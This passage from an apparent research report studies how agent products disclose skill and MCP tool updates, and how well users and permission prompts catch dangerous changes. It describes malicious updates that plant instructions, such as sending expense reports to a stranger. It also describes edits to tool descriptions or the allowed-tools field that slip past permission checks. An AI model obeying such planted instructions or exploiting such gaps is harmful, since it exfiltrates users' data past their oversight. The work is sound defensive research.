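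The percentages come from a program that searched for text patterns, and Wen did not check its results by hand. Some of the patterns are loose. The phrase "does not" counts as a statement of limits, so "this tool does not need a password" could qualify, and a heading that says "Usage" can count as an example. The program could also miss a good example that uses none of the expected words. The percentages are approximate even for cybersecurity skills, and other fields may differ. The percentages also describe skills at one point in time, so they don't show whether updates make the explanations better or worse.

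### Does the new text predict what the agent does?

Wang and colleagues gave agents the old and new versions of the same skill to test how closely their behaviour follows a change in the text.

The study used revisions in which a skill's author had added a rule naming a specific command, file or identifier, so that a program could check it. A language model then wrote a request that called for the rule without mentioning it. Each model tested received the request three times: with only the skill's name and description, with those plus the old text, and with those plus the new text. The difference between the last two conditions shows the effect of the revision.

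In one case, an update to a skill for organising notes added an instruction to read a file listing the user's projects. In the test, the agent had to save a note in the correct project folder. None of the 80 answers from 16 models mentioned the file with the old skill, compared with 43 of 80 with the new one. The added instruction clearly affected the answers, but almost half of them still didn't mention the file.

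The main test used 300 such requests and 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On average, the models followed the added rule about 25% of the time with the old skill and 66% with the new one, a gain of about 41 percentage points. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained 42 to 45 points on a smaller set of requests.

A model can pass that test by mentioning a command without running it. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave four agents 80 tasks in a sandbox, where they could run commands and write files. All four took the required action more often with the new skill:

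| Agent's model | Old skill | New skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% | 62% |
| Devstral Small | 44% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 81% |

The average gain was 23 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 31. It fell to 12 points when the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, as they do in real products. Part of the reason is that the agents didn't always see the new rule. Reading the skill displayed it only about 70% of the time, because the sandbox cut off long outputs. When the rule was displayed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on it in 88% of attempts and Qwen 3.5-27B in 61%.

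People then judged the finished work from three of the agents without knowing which version each agent had used. The share they judged correct rose by an average of 10 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rise was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance with the number of tasks available.

These results can help a reader judge which changes to take seriously. A new rule had most of its effect when it named a command or file that the old skill had not mentioned. If the old skill already mentioned it, the average gain was only 8 points. Revisions that changed only prose or examples barely affected how well the models followed existing rules.

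Removing a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 points, so a view of the changes should show deletions as clearly as additions. For example, a user should be able to see easily that an extension's author has removed "ask before deleting files".

But the text didn't show which rules would work. In about one in five combinations of rule and model, adding the rule made the text longer but didn't detectably change compliance. Some of these rules described things the models already did, and others described things the models didn't do even with the rule present. A person probably couldn't tell these two groups apart by reading the rules.

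Because an agent may not follow every instruction, a careful user deciding whether to accept an update should probably assume that the agent will follow the worrying instructions and might not follow the reassuring ones. If a new sentence tells the agent to send expense reports to a stranger, a 60% chance that the agent obeys is reason enough to refuse the update. The same chance is poor protection if the new sentence says "never send files outside this folder".

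The experiment supports that advice only in part. It used ordinary revisions by maintainers, so it doesn't show how often agents obey instructions that their models have learned to refuse. It also left out many prohibitions because they are difficult to check by searching for a word. Finally, every request in the experiment called for the new rule, but an estimated 25% of the real changes that authors later made in the same projects needed it, based on an annotator's review of 100 changes. An agent could therefore behave normally for weeks after an update because no task had yet called for the new instruction.

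The models in the sandbox are old by current standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, dates from September 2025. Their age may matter less than expected, since Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between successive generations within the model families they tested. But they ran the models without extended reasoning, and turning it on might change how models handle rules.

### Lay users and long texts

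The calculation above assumes that users read what the product shows them, but research on software licences and terms of service suggests that very few would. These documents differ from skill instructions in length and purpose, but people encounter both before they can use something they want.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Nobody had told the shoppers they were in an experiment, so this is good evidence about ordinary behaviour.

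In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a social network that didn't exist. Its terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this. The terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read at a normal speed, but the students who opened them spent less than a minute on average.

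A skill update is much easier to read. The whole text of an average skill takes about four minutes, and a typical set of changed lines takes less than half a minute. The text also describes a job the user wants done, often in plainer language than a licence. More people would probably read it, and they could understand some of the important changes without technical knowledge. For example, anyone who files expense reports can spot an instruction to send them to an unfamiliar address.

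A lay reader can't do the same with a command that downloads and runs a program. They may not recognise it as a risk, and if they do, they can't easily tell a normal installation from a dangerous one. The setup guide in the skills.sh campaign would have been especially hard to judge, because users expect setup guides to contain installation commands.

### Programmers and code review

Programmers are better equipped to read a skill update, and for now they are probably a large share of the people who receive one, since 61.3% of the plug-ins in Hereiz and colleagues' collection were for software engineering. Programmers also routinely read each other's changes before accepting them. This practice, called code review, is the closest professional equivalent to checking an update line by line, but experiments show that reviewers often miss security problems.

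For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers did not reliably do better, although a study this small could have missed a moderate difference.

Braz and colleagues tested a simpler case in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021). They asked developers to review a change containing a common vulnerability that should have been easy to detect. Several developers missed it, according to the summary in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022). When the researchers told these developers that the change contained a vulnerability, a significant portion could find it.

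A second experiment, *Less is More* (2022), gave participants code containing two vulnerabilities. It asked some of them to pay attention to security and gave others a checklist as well. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* summarises the result as showing that asking reviewers to think about security could help them detect the vulnerabilities.

So a product could improve its users' chances of spotting a problem by telling them what to look for, such as new destinations for their files. It can't easily reproduce the stronger help in the first Braz experiment, because the researchers knew that a vulnerability was present, whereas a warning on every update would be wrong nearly every time. The everyday situation is closer to the condition in which the researchers told the developers nothing.

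Programmers also routinely install other people's code without reviewing it, and many assume that somebody else has checked it. Imtiaz and Williams tested that assumption in *Are Your Dependencies Code Reviewed?* (2023). They took the 1,000 most downloaded packages from each of four public registries and checked whether a second person had reviewed the changes in the latest ten updates. Only 9% of the packages had full review for every update examined. The rest contained at least some code that their own projects had apparently not reviewed. Skills often come from smaller projects, which probably review no more of their code.

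Suppose, for illustration, that one update in 300 is deliberately harmful, roughly the share of malicious skills in ESET's scan. A user who reads the whole text of every update would read for about 21 hours for each harmful update they encounter, and one who reads only the changed lines would read for about an hour and a half. If the user overlooks half of the harmful updates, both figures double for each one caught. At ten updates a month, the user would then catch about one harmful update every five years.

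## What does a list of capability changes reveal, and what does it miss?

A list of capability changes is much shorter than the full text of an update, and software can produce it without working out what the extension does. The software only has to compare the declaration the user approved with the one in the update and show the user what is new. A declaration here means any part of an extension that states in a fixed format what the extension can use or accept, such as a browser extension's permissions or a tool's input schema.

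Let *G* be the set of permissions the user has granted and *R* the set that the new version requires. The list is *R* \ *G*, the permissions in *R* that are not in *G*. Permissions the author has removed don't appear, because removing them only reduces what the extension can do. If the list is empty, the product can install the update without asking the user.

The agent products described earlier don't appear to show users a list of capability changes when an extension is updated. Browsers and workplace software have working versions of such a list, and these show which details matter.

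### Chrome's permission warnings

Chrome checks for new versions of extensions at startup and every few hours, and installs them automatically (Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*), so users aren't asked to approve most updates. But if an update adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension, shows a dialog about the new permission, and turns the extension back on only if the user accepts (Google's *Permission warning guidelines*).

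Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a document from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser decides by comparing the warnings a user would see for the old and new sets of permissions, rather than the permissions themselves. The two comparisons can give different results because some permissions, such as storage, seem harmless enough to have no warning, and others fall under a broader permission. For example, an extension that can read the user's browsing history can already work out which sites they visit most, so Chrome doesn't show a separate warning for that.

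Suppose an extension already has access to the browsing history. An update that adds two permissions to its declaration, storage and the list of most-visited sites, would install silently. But an update that adds access to the user's bank website would stop the extension until the user answered.

Chrome also compares the new version's permissions with all those the user has granted and not revoked, including any the previous version didn't use. If version 1 of an extension has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 brings it back, people who installed version 1 see no prompt, but people who started with version 2 do. This spares users a repeated question, but someone who accepted the permission two years ago may have forgotten about it.

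Extension developers find it hard to predict whether an update will prompt users. Lobanov (2025), in *Extension new permissions*, asked whether every new permission would produce a prompt. Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers at Google, replied that most permissions with a warning do, unless the user has already agreed to something wider. Idrees (2025), in the later thread *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, asked whether only new websites trigger a prompt. Dunk answered that Chrome reacts to any increase in access and that the logic is complicated. Google offers a testing tool that shows developers in advance what their users will see.

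The comparison also depends on a record of which permissions the user approved. When Chrome synchronises extensions between a user's devices, it records the approved version but not the approved permissions. If the user signs in on a second computer after a new version has come out, Chrome may disable the extension there even though the new version requires no additional permissions.

### Lists of permitted network hosts

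Chrome's warnings mostly cover what an extension can read or change. Users of an agent extension would often also want to know where their data can go. Forge, Atlassian's platform for third-party apps for its workplace programs Jira and Confluence, requires app authors to declare this.

A Forge app has to name the outside domains that its server-side code contacts, and calls to any other domain fail (Atlassian's *Runtime egress permissions*). According to Atlassian's *App versions*, an update that adds an outside address or a scope (a permission to use some kind of data in an Atlassian product) is a major version. By default, a customer's site keeps its old version until its administrator consents to the new one. Other updates are minor versions, which Forge installs automatically.

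The division is close to *R* \ *G*, with some exceptions. If the author has already declared an address for the app's server-side code, adding it to the part that runs in the user's browser is a minor change, presumably because data could already go there. But removing a scope creates a major version, so administrators sometimes have to approve an app that requests less access.

Developers can run a command that prints two major versions of an app side by side. In Atlassian's example, the older version declares no outside addresses, while the newer one lists google.com for ordinary traffic and sentry.com for analytics. A person could understand the difference in seconds. But the command runs in the app's own project folder, so it mainly helps the app's author. Administrators approve the upgrade from the screen where they manage apps.

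When an update needs consent and nobody responds, the old version stays in use. In *Major version trap*, a post on Atlassian's developer forum, a developer complains that administrators don't update apps by hand, and that a single major version can leave 70 to 90% of installations on old code. The developer gives no data for this figure, but the mechanism is plausible. The complaint was prompted by a new permission for storing data, a kind of permission that Chrome doesn't warn about.

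Atlassian's Rolling releases option avoids some of this problem. The new code starts running immediately with the old permissions, and the app gets additional permissions when the administrator approves them. A security fix can reach everyone without waiting for the administrator to approve an unrelated feature.

Figma, a design program, does not require an organisation to approve updates to a plug-in it has already approved, according to an unofficial copy of Figma's help centre from June 2025. Figma e-mails the organisation's administrators if an update changes the plug-in's network access or its optional security disclosure.

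These designs differ most in what happens if the person ignores the message:

| Platform | Change that triggers a message | Recipient | Result if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A permission with a warning that earlier grants don't cover | The user | The extension stays off |
| Forge, default | A new outside address or scope, and some other changes | The site's administrator | The site keeps the old version |
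| Forge, Rolling releases | The same | The site's administrator | The new code runs with the old permissions |
| Figma, for organisations | Changed network access or security disclosure | The organisation's administrators | The new version stays in use |

An agent product could use any of these. Chrome's approach puts the most pressure on users to accept, because they can't use a tool they rely on until they do. Forge's default lets them wait, but waiting also delays any security fixes in the same update.

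A declared host also identifies only the computer that receives the data, and many people may have accounts on it. In one of Atlassian's examples, an app sends data to Google Analytics using an account identifier written into the app's code. If the developer replaced that identifier with someone else's, the data would go to a different Google customer, but the list of hosts would stay the same.

### The SchemaCaps rule

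MCP tools have no list of permissions like Chrome's, but their input schemas limit what an agent can ask them to do. In their survey, Ameur and colleagues found no client that asked for re-approval after a schema widened. They propose a rule for when a client should ask.

Programmers usually judge a schema change by backward compatibility, meaning that every call that worked before still works. This test protects other programs from breaking, but it is a poor guide to permissions because a tool can still accept all the old calls and also start accepting more dangerous ones.

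Under the SchemaCaps rule, a client may accept a new schema silently only if no argument that matters can take a value it couldn't take before. An argument matters if its value can change what an action targets, where data goes, which account the tool acts for, or how a command runs. Search filters, page numbers and ordinary content don't count.

To write the rule down, let *S* be the schema the user approved and *S*′ the new one. Let *C*(*S*) be the set of all calls that *S* accepts. Let *K* be the set of arguments that matter, and let *V*(*K*, *S*) be all the combinations of values those arguments can have in an accepted call. The two tests are then:

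- Backward compatible: *C*(*S*) ⊆ *C*(*S*′)
- Safe to accept silently: *V*(*K*, *S*′) ⊆ *V*(*K*, *S*)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The compatibility test has the old schema on the left, so an update passes only if it removes nothing. The safety test has the old schema on the right, so an update that adds anything fails.

Ameur and colleagues illustrate the difference with Desktop Commander, an MCP server whose `execute_command` tool runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool accepted two arguments, `command` and `timeout_ms` (a time limit), and rejected calls with any other arguments. Version 0.1.35 added a third, `shell`, which can be any text. A shell is the program that interprets a typed command, such as Bash or PowerShell.

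Every old call to the tool still worked, so the change was backward compatible. But consider the values `shell` could take. Under the old schema there was only one possibility, that the call contained no such argument, which Ameur and colleagues write as ⊥. The new schema allows ⊥ and every possible piece of text:

- *V*(`shell`, *S*) = {⊥}
- *V*(`shell`, *S*′) = {⊥} ∪ {all text strings}

The new set is not contained in the old one, so the client has to ask.

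How much this change matters depends on the user's other protections. Suppose a user has a rule, written for Bash, that permits only certain commands. The same command can do something different in another shell, so the rule no longer describes what may run. A user without such a rule loses much less, because the old tool already accepted any command, and a command in one shell can usually start another shell. A capability list would show `shell` as new in both cases.

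### Changes that are easy to overlook

Comparing arguments one at a time can miss a new capability. Suppose a tool deletes a document and requires the caller to supply either its `id` or its `full_path`. If an update drops this requirement, a call can omit both, and the server then decides which document to delete. Comparing each argument separately wouldn't reveal this change, because callers could already omit either one if they supplied the other. When a schema links arguments in this way, the SchemaCaps software doesn't try to check the change and has the client ask the user.

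A changed default can also change what a call does. If an update switches a website publishing tool's default from the test site to the live site, a call that doesn't name a site now publishes to the live site. The rule therefore covers values filled in by default as well as those the agent typed. This was rare in the pilot study below, where only one of the compatible changes involved a changed default.

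Schemas can also permit arguments that they don't name. If an update makes a tool accept any extra field, a client can report that change but can't tell the user what the extra fields do. A developer could add this permission in one update and declare a `webhookUrl` in the next, after the client had accepted unnamed fields. SchemaCaps treats the earlier update as the widening of capabilities and prompts the user then. An honest prompt would have to read something like "this tool now accepts additional information of any kind", which gives the user little basis for a decision.

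SchemaCaps doesn't let the server's author decide which arguments matter, since a malicious author would label a dangerous argument as harmless. The client can keep its own list instead. Without one, it treats every argument as important, which is safe but produces questions about minor changes, such as a new `priority` field on a report.

One shortcut is to guess an argument's importance from its name, for example by treating any argument with "url" in its name as important. Ameur and colleagues tested a program that did this against human judgement. About a quarter of the arguments it flagged were not important, and it missed at least 40% of the important ones, including `saveScript`.

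People didn't find the task easy either. Two of the paper's authors labelled 176 arguments separately and agreed on 84% of them. Most disagreements were over borderline identifiers that one of them had marked "unsure". Even specialists with a written definition had trouble deciding whether an argument matters, so a short prompt that shows only the "important" changes will sometimes omit one that a careful user would want to see.

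### The pilot on 39 servers

To see how often such changes occur, Ameur and colleagues collected 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. The servers included official reference servers and some of the most downloaded servers by other authors. The researchers installed each release, retrieved its list of tools, and compared the tools with those in the previous release of the same server in the collection.

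They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema had changed from one release to the next. Of these, 580 were backward compatible, but 412 of the 580 widened something, and a client that checked only for compatibility would have silently accepted them. Most were probably harmless additions, but at least 76 added or widened an argument that matters under the definition above, such as one that sets the target of an action, the destination of data or the mode of execution.

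Some of the 76 are easy to explain to a user. A server for GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, gained an argument that specifies which project to act on. A server for Firecrawl, a service that collects text from web pages, gained a `webhookUrl` argument. In a list, these could appear as "can now choose a different project" and "can now send results to a web address".

Ameur and colleagues also counted how many approvals different rules would have required over the whole period:

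| When the client asks | Approvals for existing tools | Including 907 new tools |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to a tool's definition | 2,004 | 2,911 |
| After any change to its input schema | 1,197 | 2,104 |
| When some old calls would stop working | 617 | 1,524 |
| Under the SchemaCaps rule | 645 | 1,552 |

SchemaCaps requires 68% fewer approvals for existing tools than asking about every change. It requires only 28 more approvals than the compatibility test, which accepts all 412 compatible widenings. The reduction is smaller when new tools are included, because every rule counts a new tool as a new capability and requires approval for it. SchemaCaps then requires 47% fewer approvals than asking about every change and 26% fewer than asking about every schema change.

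SchemaCaps averages about 2.7 items per release, counting new tools, which is a short list compared with the text of a typical skill. But the number varies widely between servers. Official servers produced about one question on an existing tool for every eight releases. Other servers produced 2.7 such questions per release, and would have produced 8.3 if the client had asked about every change.

These are counts of changed tools, not of separate interruptions to the user. One server for automating mobile phones added the same two arguments, both for file locations on the user's computer, to 37 tools. A sensible product would report this change to the user once.

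That server is also a reason not to generalise from the pilot. Before people corrected its labels, Ameur and colleagues' name-guessing program flagged 84 compatible changes as important, all in six servers. Two of those servers, one for mobile phones and one for tracking software errors, accounted for 62 of the changes. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their sample of servers, the flagged share of compatible changes ranged from 3.5% to 25.2%. The pilot shows that important changes get past a compatibility test, but it can't show how often this happens across all servers. It also covers only servers that run on the user's own machine. Remote servers, which can change without a release, might well change more often.

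Many of the 645 questions would be about minor changes. If 76 concerned an important argument, that would be about one in eight. The true share could be higher because the researchers didn't look for important arguments in changes that broke old calls. They didn't ask users which questions seemed unnecessary, and they warn that 645 questions in 21 months could still lead people to approve without looking.

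Ameur and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, helped them draft the paper and write the code. They say they specified the study themselves, tested the code and checked every figure, and that people labelled the arguments without AI. This matters because nearly all the counts come from that code, and early versions of it contained mistakes. In a test with artificial schemas, the version that the conference's reviewers saw silently accepted 27 of 330 dangerous changes, while the corrected version accepted none. The code and data are public, so other researchers can repeat the counts, but until they do, the exact numbers deserve some caution.

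### New wording and hidden behaviour

The first two rows of the table differ by 807 approvals, or 40% of the 2,004 changes, because some updates altered only a tool's description or title. SchemaCaps ignores all of these updates because the tool accepts the same inputs as before.

Most of these edits were probably clarifications, but the pilot didn't examine them, and some may have changed how a model uses the tool. Suppose a tool saves notes to a shared folder, and an update adds "always use this to back up the user's documents" to its description. The agent may start copying documents to the shared folder, but a list of capability changes would be empty because the tool has the same arguments and can do nothing new.

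A product could add a line such as "description changed" to the list. That would be accurate, but users would learn only that there is new text to read. To judge the change, they would need to see that text, which requires full-text disclosure for that part of the extension.

Changes in the server's own code are harder to show. Ameur and colleagues ran a small test of such a change with a server that sends reports. A script replaced the language model and followed a malicious instruction to forward reports to an outsider. SchemaCaps stopped the attack when the update widened the address argument. When the server's behaviour changed but its schema stayed the same, the attack succeeded under every rule they tried, including asking after any change to the definition, because the definition hadn't changed.

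The same limit applies to Chrome. If an extension already has permission to read every page so that it can check spelling, an update could make it also record what the user reads. The update would need no new permission, so Chrome would install it automatically.

Authors can also combine a visible improvement with a hidden change. If an update makes an argument stricter and also changes the tool's behaviour, SchemaCaps accepts it without prompting the user. A client that prompts the user after any schema change would at least have stopped the update and let the user look into it. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of prompting less often.

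### Broad permissions granted early

A comparison can only show capabilities beyond those the user has already allowed. An extension that requests every capability at the start may therefore never trigger another prompt, while one that starts with very few will trigger a prompt whenever it adds more.

In Chrome, if an extension already has access to all Google sites, an update that names Google Maps adds nothing to the list. An extension with access to every website can also request permission to read details of the user's open tabs without triggering another warning. Chrome treats these permissions as redundant, but a user who accepted "every website" for an ad blocker might still want to know that a later version has started to work on their email.

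Users can cause the same problem by granting more than an extension requested. Chromium describes a control that lets a user allow an extension on all of google.com even though it asked only for google.com/maps. If the extension later requests another part of google.com, Chrome grants the request automatically.

Network hosts and tool arguments work the same way. Forge accepts wildcard declarations such as `*.ingest.sentry.io`, so a later version can contact any new address ending in `.ingest.sentry.io` without changing its declaration. If an MCP tool's `destination` argument accepted any text from the start, it can't widen under the SchemaCaps rule, because there is no value left to add.

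A developer who has seen users abandon an extension after a permission prompt has a reason to request too many permissions when users first install it, because asking for everything the extension might ever need could avoid another prompt later. Google's guidelines instead recommend requesting only what the extension's main function needs, partly because users are more likely to install such extensions.

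Google also lets an extension's author declare a permission as optional, in which case Chrome prompts the user when the extension first needs it, without disabling anything. For example, a recipe-saving extension could request access to a shopping site when the user first clicks "order ingredients". The user would then have some idea why the extension needed access, which they wouldn't if the same permission appeared in an update notice. However, Chrome saves the user's answer, so they see no second prompt if the extension gives up the permission and later requests it again.

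The effect of early grants is especially strong for agent extensions because, as *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out, a skill starts with all the access the agent has. In the notation above, *G* is then everything the agent can do, so *R* \ *G* is empty for every update, including a malicious one.

### What a skill's allowed-tools field controls

Descriptions of the allowed-tools field in skills differ on whether it limits which tools the agent can use. In Claude Code, at least, the field "does not restrict which tools are available", according to Anthropic's documentation. It lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user, from the moment the skill starts until the user sends their next message. All other tools remain available under the user's normal settings.

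An update that adds a tool to the allowed-tools field doesn't let the skill do anything new, but it removes a permission prompt. For example, an update to the expense-report skill might add an instruction to e-mail a copy to a new address and also list the e-mail tool under allowed-tools. Claude Code might have shown the user the message and its recipient before sending, but the second change lets it send the message without doing so, unless the user has set a stricter rule.

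A product should therefore show changes to allowed-tools and describe them accurately. "Can now send e-mail" would be misleading if the skill could always do so. "Will no longer ask before sending e-mail" makes clear what the user is giving up. The wording matters even more for a field that can cover many actions. In the example in the Agent Skills specification, a skill pre-approves only the commands of two named programs. A short edit could replace these entries with one for all commands, and the skill could then run any command without asking.

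Claude Code applies the field even to skills in a project folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill can use the field to give itself broad access, and advises people to review it before running Claude Code on someone else's project. Organisations can make Claude Code ignore the field and rely on their own permission rules.

Claude Code also has a field that does restrict a skill, disallowed-tools, which removes tools until the user's next message. Deleting a tool from this field gives the skill more freedom, so the product would have to report deletions instead of additions. The field is not part of the shared specification, so authors who want their skills to work in other products may leave it out.

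Comparing the fields can also miss commands in the body of a skill. In Claude Code, an author can mark a line of SKILL.md so that the product runs a command and puts its output into the text before the model reads it. Claude Code checks these commands against the user's permission rules but doesn't prompt the user while it prepares the text. An update could add such a line without changing any field. Software could find it by searching the text for the marker, which would be a useful addition to a list of capability changes. (Claude Code doesn't run these commands on the user's machine if the skill arrived through their claude.ai account.)

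The specification has no field for permitted network hosts. Skill authors can mention network access under "compatibility", which is free text of up to 500 characters. One of the specification's examples says a skill requires "access to the internet". Forge identifies which hosts are new in an update, but software can't do that from a description like this.

### Better declarations for skills

*SkillGuard* (2026) proposes to fill this gap with a manifest, a separate file in which each skill declares the capabilities it may need. The capabilities have general names, such as one for interacting with websites, and the software translates each product's own tools into them, so the same manifest could work in several agent products. Each entry can also carry conditions and a message for people to read. If skill authors provided manifests, a product could compare the old and new ones and show the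 additions.

Another approach is to infer the capabilities. *Beyond Maliciousness* looks for evidence in a skill's files that it may run commands, read files, send data over the network or use credentials. This doesn't require the skill author's cooperation, and it would work for existing skills. But the result is an estimate. A script that downloads its instructions when it runs may show little evidence of what it will do, and a skill that only explains how to protect passwords might appear to use them.

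Even an accurate list would be empty for many skill updates. Most of the changes Huang and colleagues classified were to a skill's text, not its scripts. Some of those edits would introduce a new command or web address, but many would only change how the agent uses abilities it already has.

The expense-report update is one of them. A manifest for that skill might already include e-mail, since the skill normally sends finished reports to the accounts department. The list would show the new address only if the manifest named every permitted recipient. That could work for a skill that always writes to the same department, but one that writes to clients would need a new entry for each client. Its user would soon be approving list changes nearly as often as they sent e-mails.

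## Do people understand permission prompts?

A list of capability changes is useful only if the person reading it knows what the entries mean. Researchers often ask whether people "understand" permissions, but that word covers at least four different abilities. Suppose a client announced the Firecrawl update from the pilot study with the line "New argument: webhookUrl". A user who handles this well has to:

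- notice the line and read it
- understand the words, in this case that a webhook URL is a web address that can receive data
- foresee the consequence, which is that text collected from web pages could now go to a stranger's server
- choose in line with their own preferences, by refusing if they would mind that and accepting if they wouldn't

People can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. They can also refuse an update for a mistaken reason and still get the outcome they wanted. Most studies measure only one or two of the four, so their percentages are hard to compare.

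### Android's install screens in 2011

In 2011, Android showed a page of permissions just before it installed an app. The user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied this page in *Android Permissions* (2012), using a survey and a laboratory study that together cover all four abilities to some extent.

The survey reached 308 Android users in the United States and Canada through advertisements inside apps. Each person saw three permission labels, drawn at random from eleven, and picked from a list what each label allowed an app to do. Some labels had more than one right answer, and people could also choose "none of these" or "I don't know".

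For the laboratory study, the researchers met 25 users from the San Francisco area in a coffee shop. They asked each person to find and install two apps on their own phone, a parking finder and a coupon app, and to think aloud while choosing the coupon app. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't mention security. Once a participant had passed the coupon app's permission page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

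Few people checked an app's permissions when installing it. In the survey, 17.5% said they had done so the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 people did, excluding one participant who had never installed an app without help. Ten others knew that the page listed permissions but skipped it, and the remaining ten didn't know the list existed, including two who thought the page contained legal terms. The close match between the survey and the observations is reassuring, although with only 24 people the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

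Understanding was also poor. Of the 302 people who answered all three survey questions, only eight got them all right, and the average person got 21% right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, but 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Many people therefore had a rough idea of a permission but overestimated or underestimated what it covered.

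The table shows some typical misreadings from the survey:

| Heading and label on the screen | A correct meaning, and the share who chose it | A wrong meaning, and the share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Services that cost you money: directly call phone numbers | Place phone calls, 35% | Charge purchases to your credit card, 32% |
| Phone calls: read phone state and identity | Read your phone number, 48% | See who you have called, 43% |
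| Your messages: read SMS or MMS | Read text messages you've received, 56% | Read e-mail messages you've received, 39% |
| Network communication: full Internet access | Send information to the application's server, 41% | Read your text messages, 12% |
| Your personal information: read calendar events | Read your calendar, 53% | Add new events to your calendar, 11% |

Felt and colleagues blame the layout for many of these mistakes. Android showed a broad heading in large type and the specific permission in small type below it. Someone who read only "Services that cost you money" might reasonably think the permission involved their credit card.

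The researchers expected people to do better with a familiar app, so they asked the coffee-shop participants to explain the permissions of one they had used recently. On average, participants explained 39% of the permissions correctly. Internet access was the easiest of the common permissions, and 68% of the 22 people who saw it described it correctly. None of the 20 people who saw "read phone state and identity" could fully explain it, and several thought it let the app listen to their calls.

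The 25 participants then answered whether the app they had chosen could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine were correct, no better than guessing. Three of the four people whose app could send messages said it couldn't, and eleven of the other 21 said theirs could, often because they thought another permission, such as Internet access, allowed it.

One of those eleven, who had some experience writing Android apps, didn't know whether sending texts needed its own permission, so he couldn't conclude anything from not seeing one on the list. To be sure that an app can't do something, a user has to know which permissions are missing from the list, and Android 2.2 had 134 in total.

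People's understanding of permissions was only loosely linked to their choices, and they sometimes acted on warnings they had misread. In the survey, 57% said they had decided against an app because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 people in the coffee shop could give details of such a case. Two of those five had done very badly at explaining permissions, including one who hadn't described any correctly.

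Felt and colleagues also found five participants who sometimes looked at permissions and understood them fairly well. The researchers suggest that such people could protect everyone else by writing reviews, since six of the 25 participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news reports. This would work less well for an update, because the reviews available on the day it arrives describe the old version.

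### Access that people did not expect

Since version 6, released in 2015, Android has asked for sensitive permissions one at a time, when an app first needs them. Later versions let users allow access to some data, such as location, only while the app is in use. The 2011 percentages therefore apply to a screen that has largely disappeared, although agent products show a fairly similar page before installing a plug-in.

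Asking for permission only at first use works well if later uses resemble the first. Shortly before Android adopted this approach, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues collected evidence on this by giving 36 people modified phones to use as their main phones for a week (*Android Permissions Remystified*, 2015). The phones logged 27 million requests for resources protected by permissions. About three quarters of the requests came when nothing on the phone showed that the app was running. Many were routine, such as checks for a network connection, but some apps looked up the user's location in the background.

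The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of twelve sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their own screenshots and guessed, from five options, what the app had been accessing. They were right 44% of the time when the app was visible and 29% of the time when it was in the background. Random guesses would be right about 20% of the time.

The researchers then told participants the answer and asked whether they would have blocked the access. Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests they reviewed this way, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. Their main reasons were that they thought the app didn't need the data for its job (53% of the requests they wanted to block) and that they considered the data private (32%). They wanted to block 43% of requests from apps in the background and 29% of requests from visible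 apps.

Some participants judged the same app and permission twice, from different screenshots. Their two answers agreed only 51% of the time, but agreement rose to 84% when the app was visible both times or in the background both times. So a person's answer in one situation did little to predict what they would want in another.

Agent products that store an approval under a tool's name keep applying it after the tool has changed, but the user might not give the same answer again. In a study by Wijesekera and colleagues, participants often changed their answer even when the app was the same and only the situation differed.

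Participants wanted to block a third of requests, but they would probably block fewer on a working phone. Saying "block" in a survey has no consequences, whereas a real refusal might stop a weather app from finding the right city. Participants may also have been wrong about what an app needed, as Wijesekera and colleagues acknowledge.

### Browser extensions and privacy labels

Browser extensions are a closer match for agent extensions, because people add them to a program they already use and the extension then works on whatever that program can access. Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues surveyed 353 browser extension users for *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (2021). Only 35% remembered seeing a permission dialogue like the one Chrome shows at installation, although some of the others may have seen one and forgotten it.

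The survey described ten things an extension might do and asked whether each was technically possible. All ten were, though some required another program on the computer. Most people (84%) knew an extension could block access to a web page, and 69% knew it could replace advertisements. Only 54% thought one could read usernames and passwords and store them on an outside server.

People seem to learn what extensions can do from the ones they know. In a study by Kariryaa and colleagues, 85% of participants used ad-blockers, by far the most common type of extension in the sample. Yet when asked whether an ad-blocker could read passwords, 40% said no and about half didn't know. The permission that lets an ad-blocker remove ads from every page also lets it read what the user types there. Users who think of an extension in terms of its job can easily miss this, and the same could happen with a skill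 meant only to format expense reports.

Participants then saw the permission dialogue for Chrome, Firefox or Safari, chosen at random, and judged the ten scenarios again. The researchers scored five of the scenarios, adding a point for each correct answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. The average score rose from 1.69 to 2.05 out of 5. It was 2.6 for people who saw Chrome's wording, 2.16 for Firefox's and 1.29 for Safari's. Scores were significantly higher with the Chrome and Firefox dialogues than with no dialogue, but the effects were small.

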